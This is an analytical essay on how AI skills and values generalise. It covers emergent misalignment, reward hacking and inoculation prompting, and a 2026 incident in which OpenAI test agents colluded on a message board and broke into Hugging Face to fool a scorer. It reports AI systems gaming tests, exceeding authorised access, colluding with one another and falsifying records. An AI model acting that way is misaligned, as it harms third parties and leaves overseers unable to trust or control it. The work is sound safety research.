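(For reinforcement learning in the second row, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0, but their four separate scores give 51.0.)

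Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores on every other test. Scores on difficult science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, and on programming from 29.7% to 40.6%. Imitation produced almost the same gain in mathematics but sharply lowered scores elsewhere, with programming falling to 21.9%. Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried their gains over better.

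The averages make the transfer look larger than it probably is. Two thirds of the gain in the second row comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average gain is about 9.5 points. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model how to plan. It may have learned to reason at greater length, or just to answer in the form the test required.

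Pretraining also complicates the comparison with humans. Foragers had never encountered calculus, but Qwen3's pretraining text had covered almost every subject in these tests. Its later mathematical training might have added new skills or made it more likely to use existing ones. Huan and colleagues found signs that it did the second. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did, and the words it most noticeably favoured afterwards included logical connectives such as "but" and "so". This evidence is only suggestive, because a small change could still add a skill.

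A better check would be to give the original model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves a certain kind of planning problem 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, it would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

If training then raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, it has made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model never succeeds in thousands of attempts and the trained one does, the case that training produced a new ability is much stronger. The scores from Huan and colleagues do not show which of these happened. They do show that broad competence can be fragile, since imitation training cut the model's scores on conversation and general knowledge by more than half.

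### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Values can change broadly too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), the journal version of work first released in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

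The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful advice. Another language model judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

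They had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. That is still well above zero, but the higher figure gives a poor idea of how the model would answer an ordinary question.

The control experiments are the most informative part. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up the apparent intention behind its answers, since the same flaw implies malice when it is slipped into a stranger's software but not when a teacher has requested it.

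Others have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models twice each. They compared copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. Two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in only one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all four large models it tested gave worse answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger for smaller models. Betley and colleagues cite experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice in which up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

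Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tracked a model with 32 billion weights during fine-tuning and doubted that stopping early would work, because the model's task performance was still improving when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein were more optimistic because, in the seven runs where their models became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last point before any clear misalignment. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached that level after eight of 40 training steps. Their result covers more models, but it relies on a test detecting the misalignment when it starts.

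Standard tests can miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour looked aligned in these tests. When the researchers added instructions about coding, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when insecure code made up a larger share of their training.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this depended largely on differences in answer length in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They concluded that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

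The leading explanation is that language models learn from their pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had a similar effect to fine-tuning on insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice. It also identified a pattern of internal activity that it associates with a toxic persona. Fine-tuning strengthened this pattern, which then appeared when the model answered unrelated questions.

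Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from fine-tuning is uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer that question afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that it is easier to make a model bad in general than bad at only one task. If they are right, a general disposition is in some sense simpler for gradient descent to find.

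### Cheating, and permission to cheat

Developers do not usually train models on malicious code, but they often reward cheating by accident. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its program. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in real programming environments used for training also behaved badly elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites this among findings that narrow misbehaviour can lead to deception and the sabotage of safety research.

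MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This matches the result for code that users had asked for. Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which it cut emergent misalignment in a smaller OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%. They warn that suitable prompts can bring back much of the suppressed behaviour.

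A later experiment at Anthropic produced a different pattern. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a large model in many environments where it could cheat. To get a better score in simulated security tests, the model then attacked systems it had no permission to touch, which it had never done before this training. But when a test had no obvious grader, or no reward for behaving badly, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

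This model resembles the CoinRun agent more than GPT-4o did after it was trained on insecure code. It had acquired something like a goal, a high score on the current task, and used its full abilities to pursue it. The score was a proxy for doing the work properly, but cheating also produced high scores, during training as well as afterwards. Because training rewarded cheating, this is partly a case of faulty rewards, whereas the CoinRun agent failed although every reward it received was correct.

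### Good behaviour spreads as well

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour would spread in the same way. They trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, using identical data for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one copy trained on more of the standard data, while the other trained on conversations about health and was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution.

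They then ran 19 tests that did not concern health. The copy with the health conversations did better on 17, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant. One test gave the models programming tasks they could complete only by cheating. Its score, where higher means less cheating, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

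In a broader version, the rewarded conversations covered 12 fields, including law, education and engineering. This model did better than the standard one on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse on three. Its behaviour also worsened less when the researchers fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers, the kind of training that produces emergent misalignment.

OpenAI ran this study on its own models, partly with tests that outsiders cannot check. The cause is also in some doubt, because the health copy differed from the other in both subject and reward. A third copy, trained on the same health conversations but rewarded only for medical accuracy, would show whether honesty and caution made the difference. The results also do not imply that a model has a single quantity of goodness that training raises or lowers. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation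 between different alignment tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order.

### What remains of the asymmetry claim

These findings rule out a simple form of the asymmetry claim, in which skills spread to new situations but values do not. Lessons about health reduced cheating in programming, and training on flawed code led to talk of enslaving people. Training a model on mathematics by imitation, however, made it worse at programming. Millidge's optimism has better support than it did in 2024, because developers who reward good behaviour in one field can apparently get some of it in others.

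A narrower form of the claim still holds, and the security-class experiment illustrates it best. Both sets of examples contained the same insecure code, and a model could learn to write such code from either. Only the set in which the user had not asked for insecure code produced a model that gave malicious answers to other questions. A developer who checked only whether the model could write the code would not have known whether it would also give such answers. Training scores can therefore establish that a model has a skill without establishing its disposition, as in the maze with the red doors.

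This is less alarming than the forecast that good goals will usually fail as capabilities grow. It implies that the wrong disposition can spread as easily as the right one, so developers have to find out which they have instilled. They also have some control over which one they instil, because adding a sentence of context to the training data was enough to change the result.

### A fair test

Comparing the two kinds of generalisation requires measuring both in one system under the same change of conditions, and none of these experiments quite does that. Huan and colleagues measured skills but not honesty. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers before counting misaligned ones, so their misalignment rate doesn't measure how much the fine-tuning reduced the model's ability. Schreiber and Goldstein come closest because they tracked task performance and alignment through the same training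 run, but the task was the one the model was trained on.

The choice of changes matters most. Shah and colleagues suggest listing features that stayed fixed during training and finding out what share of them cause goal misgeneralisation when they vary. Suppose researchers pick 100 such changes at random for a game like CoinRun, with these invented results:

| Result of the change | Number of changes |
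|---|---|
| The agent loses its skill | 40 |
| It keeps its skill and still does what was intended | 50 |
| It keeps its skill and pursues something else | 10 |

The agent keeps its skill after 60 of the 100 changes, and in 50 of those 60 cases (about 83%) it does the intended thing. By this count, capabilities are more fragile than goals, and the asymmetry claim is false for this agent. A researcher who published only the other ten cases, in which the agent skilfully does something unintended, would give readers the opposite impression.

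The 83% still needs careful interpretation because most changes do not test which goal the agent is pursuing. If the coin stays at the end of the level and only the background changes, an agent that runs to the right will look aligned. Suppose the intended goal and its rival lead to different behaviour in only 12 of the 60 cases. The agent then chose correctly in two of the 12, or about 17%. The 83% estimates how often the agent would do the right thing if the real world changed in the same ways as the test. The 17% is a better guide to what the agent is pursuing and to what it would do if it gained the power to create new situations.

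When an agent loses its skill, its behaviour no longer reveals its goal. Researchers could give it a little practice at moving around in the new conditions, with rewards that do not favour either goal, and then see where it goes. The same method would work for a language model. Researchers might give it unfamiliar software tools and measure how well it completes tasks with them and how often it cheats or misleads the user while doing so. They would need a control model with matched harmless training, several runs of each model, questions fixed in advance, and some tests that resemble the training data, because misalignment can appear only in those tests.

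They would also have to repeat the test on models of different sizes. The asymmetry claim is a forecast about systems more capable than any of these, and a gap between skills and goals in one model cannot show whether the gap grows with capability. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, but it affected about 20% of answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Those figures measure only the disposition, and a fair test would also need matching figures for skill.

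## What frontier AI systems do with abilities they were not trained for

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so skilled at attacking computer systems that only selected organisations were given access. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills. Three months later, AI agents at OpenAI used similar skills to break into a company's systems, which their task did not authorise them to access. Neither case was designed as an experiment, so the causes are harder to establish than in CoinRun, but these systems are much more like the ones that worry supporters of the analogy.

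### Where Mythos Preview got its skills

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which require a model to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete tasks at this level before April 2025.

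AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later. In all these tests, AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

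Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index of cyber skill and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits weaknesses that someone has already found. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding new ones, because companies also began spending much more on looking for them. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

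Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, quotes Anthropic's security researchers as calling Claude Mythos's cybersecurity skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, stating that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. If so, this looks like an example of the transfer claim, with abilities trained on one kind of work appearing in another.

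But the model could have learned about security in several other ways. Pretraining text from the internet includes decades of vulnerability reports, hacking tutorials and solutions to security competitions. Anthropic also trained the model to write and repair software, and a programmer who can see why a piece of code is unsafe already knows much of how to attack it. The model is better compared to an experienced antelope tracker who follows a zebra than to a forager who builds a rocket, because its new ability is close to what it was trained on.

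Training may also have rewarded hacking by accident. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid conjectures that a model trained by reinforcement learning on huge numbers of programming tasks will find flaws in the tasks, and that each flaw it exploits for reward trains it a little in breaking systems. He has no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but OpenAI later found rewarded exploits of this kind in its own training runs.

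Outsiders cannot check any of these explanations, because Anthropic has not disclosed the training data. The best experiment would be to train a second version of the model without security texts or exploitable tasks and run AISI's tests on it. Only a developer could afford this, and filtering the data would be difficult, since bugs and their fixes appear throughout ordinary code. For now, Mythos Preview is good evidence that developers can produce a powerful ability without aiming for it, but it does little to show that an ability can appear without relevant training.

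### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the public internet.

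According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms about its agents on 27 June and 5 July, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

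Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack.

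The agents aimed to learn from Hugging Face how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Most observers had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Platformer, a technology newsletter, was among those that corrected this assumption after the investigation.

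The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent might want earlier records either to understand the scorer or to find solutions.

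The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check on how they obtained the flag, so any of them could have submitted it for full marks. An agent could submit only once, at the end of its run, so it had no easy way to test its belief, and Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects false beliefs did not apply.

The agents were mostly right about what they were allowed to do. In a small sample of records, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents noted the user had authorised access only to the target server, and that none concluded the attack was part of the task. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% soon joined in. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious.

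### How training could have produced this

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of part of its environment, changed the time and earned the reward, and training then made similar behaviour more likely.

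Impossible tasks also played a part in July. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to take part. An agent that gives up on an impossible task does no harm, but developers want agents that keep trying, because persistence helps with difficult tasks that can be solved.

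Much of the incident is therefore a case of faulty rewards, as with the model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek high scores. OpenAI wanted its agents to stay within their tasks, but some of its training had taught them to do otherwise. Training had not clearly instilled the intended goal, so it would be misleading to say that a good goal failed to carry over.

The agents' willingness to help one another fits goal misgeneralisation better. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that might help the others, and a few ended their runs early this way. An agent pursuing only its own score would have left those risks to others. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began with training in which agents worked in teams through an official tool. Cooperating was right in that setting, but the agents went on to cooperate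 with strangers who were cheating. This explanation is uncertain because OpenAI also found training runs that had rewarded unofficial communication.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that it gives to customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but the results are consistent with the earlier finding that a sentence of context can change how a model behaves.

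### When cheating hides the skill

The July agents used a great deal of skill on something other than the task, and this also makes skill difficult to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

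| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A small invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is then:

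Cheating counts as failure: 3 / 10 = 30%

Cheating attempts discarded: 3 / 6 = 50%

Cheating counts as success: 7 / 10 = 70%

None of these figures measures how many of the four tasks the model could have solved without cheating. METR does not regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The lack of a robust measurement is a problem because any fair test of the asymmetry claim needs a reliable figure for skill.

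METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because developers who can see this much misbehaviour would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and researchers would need access to a developer's internal systems to find out which.

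### A steady index and a sudden score

The trends of 2026 appear to conflict on the suddenness claim. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one general score. Epoch reported in a September 2026 note that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. But Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

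Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve, give a very different impression. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when it released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both trends can be real, because a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden improvement in results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a puzzle takes 50 correct moves in a row and any mistake means failure. The chance of solving it is then:

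With 90% of moves correct: 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

With 95% of moves correct: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

With 99% of moves correct: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%

A modest improvement in accuracy on single moves, from 90% to 99%, can take a model from failing almost every long puzzle to solving most of them. ARC-AGI-3 does not work exactly like this, but any test with long chains of steps behaves similarly. A broad index evens out such jumps because it includes tests of many difficulties, some with scores already near the maximum and others with scores that have barely begun to rise.

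The result also depends partly on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up for comparing models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working information. Developers had also known about this kind of puzzle for months and could have prepared their models for it, so part of the rise may not be transfer to an unfamiliar subject.

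Cyber skills lie between these two patterns. In November 2025, AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that this could be a new trend or a single jump.

Soares predicts a fast jump across many domains at once, and the general index shows no sign of one up to September 2026. But the index cannot rule out a sudden change in a particular ability that matters. A company with weak defences may be safe from a model that completes 16 of the 32 steps in an attack, but in serious trouble with one that completes them all. Pope describes human evolution in a similar way, with brains improving smoothly and results changing abruptly.

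### Building on earlier discoveries

Byrnes judged in 2025 that public AI models could not yet generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves to any significant degree. AI systems' mathematical work in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that judgement.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. This is a large improvement in skill, but a system can solve problems with known answers one at a time and forget each afterwards.

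New theorems are more relevant. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind a claim OpenAI made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

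A proof that passes the check in Lean correctly proves the formal statement. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the paper claims, and judge whether the result is important. One day was far too short for anyone to check the hundreds of other manuscripts. The number 722 is therefore a count of claims, some much better established than others.

If a good share of the results hold up, the model can generate ideas, and Lean can help select them without human judgement. Accumulation is harder to establish. Mathematicians build on each other's theorems, and the manuscripts would be a similar achievement if the model had used its earlier results to reach later ones, or learned from them permanently. But it might instead have worked on hundreds of separate problems in parallel. Byrnes's judgement also covered only public models, and OpenAI's is unreleased.

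The message board at OpenAI is a clearer example of accumulation, though nobody wanted it. One agent was running out of time and left its notes to another that had the same task and much more time. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. Agents proposed theories about how their surroundings worked, and others rejected the ones that did not fit new observations. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with far more time.

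This resembles cumulative culture on a small scale, because the knowledge lasted longer than the agents that discovered it. It went on for less than a week in the records the investigators studied, served one narrow purpose, and did not change the models' weights during that time. But OpenAI's research model had trained during an earlier period when agents were already leaving each other messages, and training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. Pope's bottleneck between generations was never complete in these systems, and here some habits passed from one group of agents into the training of a model that later agents used.

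### Mistake, habit or goal?

An unintended action can have different causes. An agent might misread its task as allowing the action. It might repeat a shortcut that earned reward in training. Or it might have a goal that it would pursue in many other situations, even after its developers tried to stop it. These causes need different remedies, such as clearer instructions for the misreading and better rewards for the shortcut.

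The agents in July probably did not misread their task, since many of them recognised in their reasoning that they were outside it. OpenAI's training records support the explanation that they took a kind of shortcut that training had rewarded. The possibility that they had a lasting goal is the most worrying and the least studied. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether an agent with such a goal would resist being switched off if that would keep it from getting a good score. It also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves on a task and a rogue AI that has escaped and is evading human control. The questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

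The large effect of OpenAI's customer instructions is evidence against a goal that the models pursue everywhere. They could still have a goal that appears only when there is something to gain, as in Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which seemed aligned in tests with no obvious grader. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer the agent a forbidden shortcut that cannot affect any score, since an agent that pursues only a high score would have no reason to take it.

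People who read the records disagree about what they mean. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She stresses the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to falsify records. A commenter replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment helped it do so. Cotra's forecast depends on the next models being more ambitious and more careful to deceive people than the July agents, which were trying to fool a scoring program and took little trouble to hide from humans.

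People can also easily misjudge how common such behaviour is, because they hear about the agents that attack a company and not about those that give up. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. Yet nearly all the agents that were on the board when the attack began took part. The 6% figure is a better guide to what a typical agent did, but it understates how often agents took part when they had the opportunity.

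Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's statement that nearly all severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic also acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during internal use, so earlier tests had missed it.

Outside investigators depend on the same companies for access. OpenAI set the dates that the July investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators could not run the research model or examine how training had produced its behaviour. They stand by their conclusions but admit that they made some editing decisions with the risk in mind that companies would stop inviting people like them. According to The Decoder's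 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would prefer an inquiry, possibly lasting months, that traces misbehaviour back to the training runs that reinforced it.
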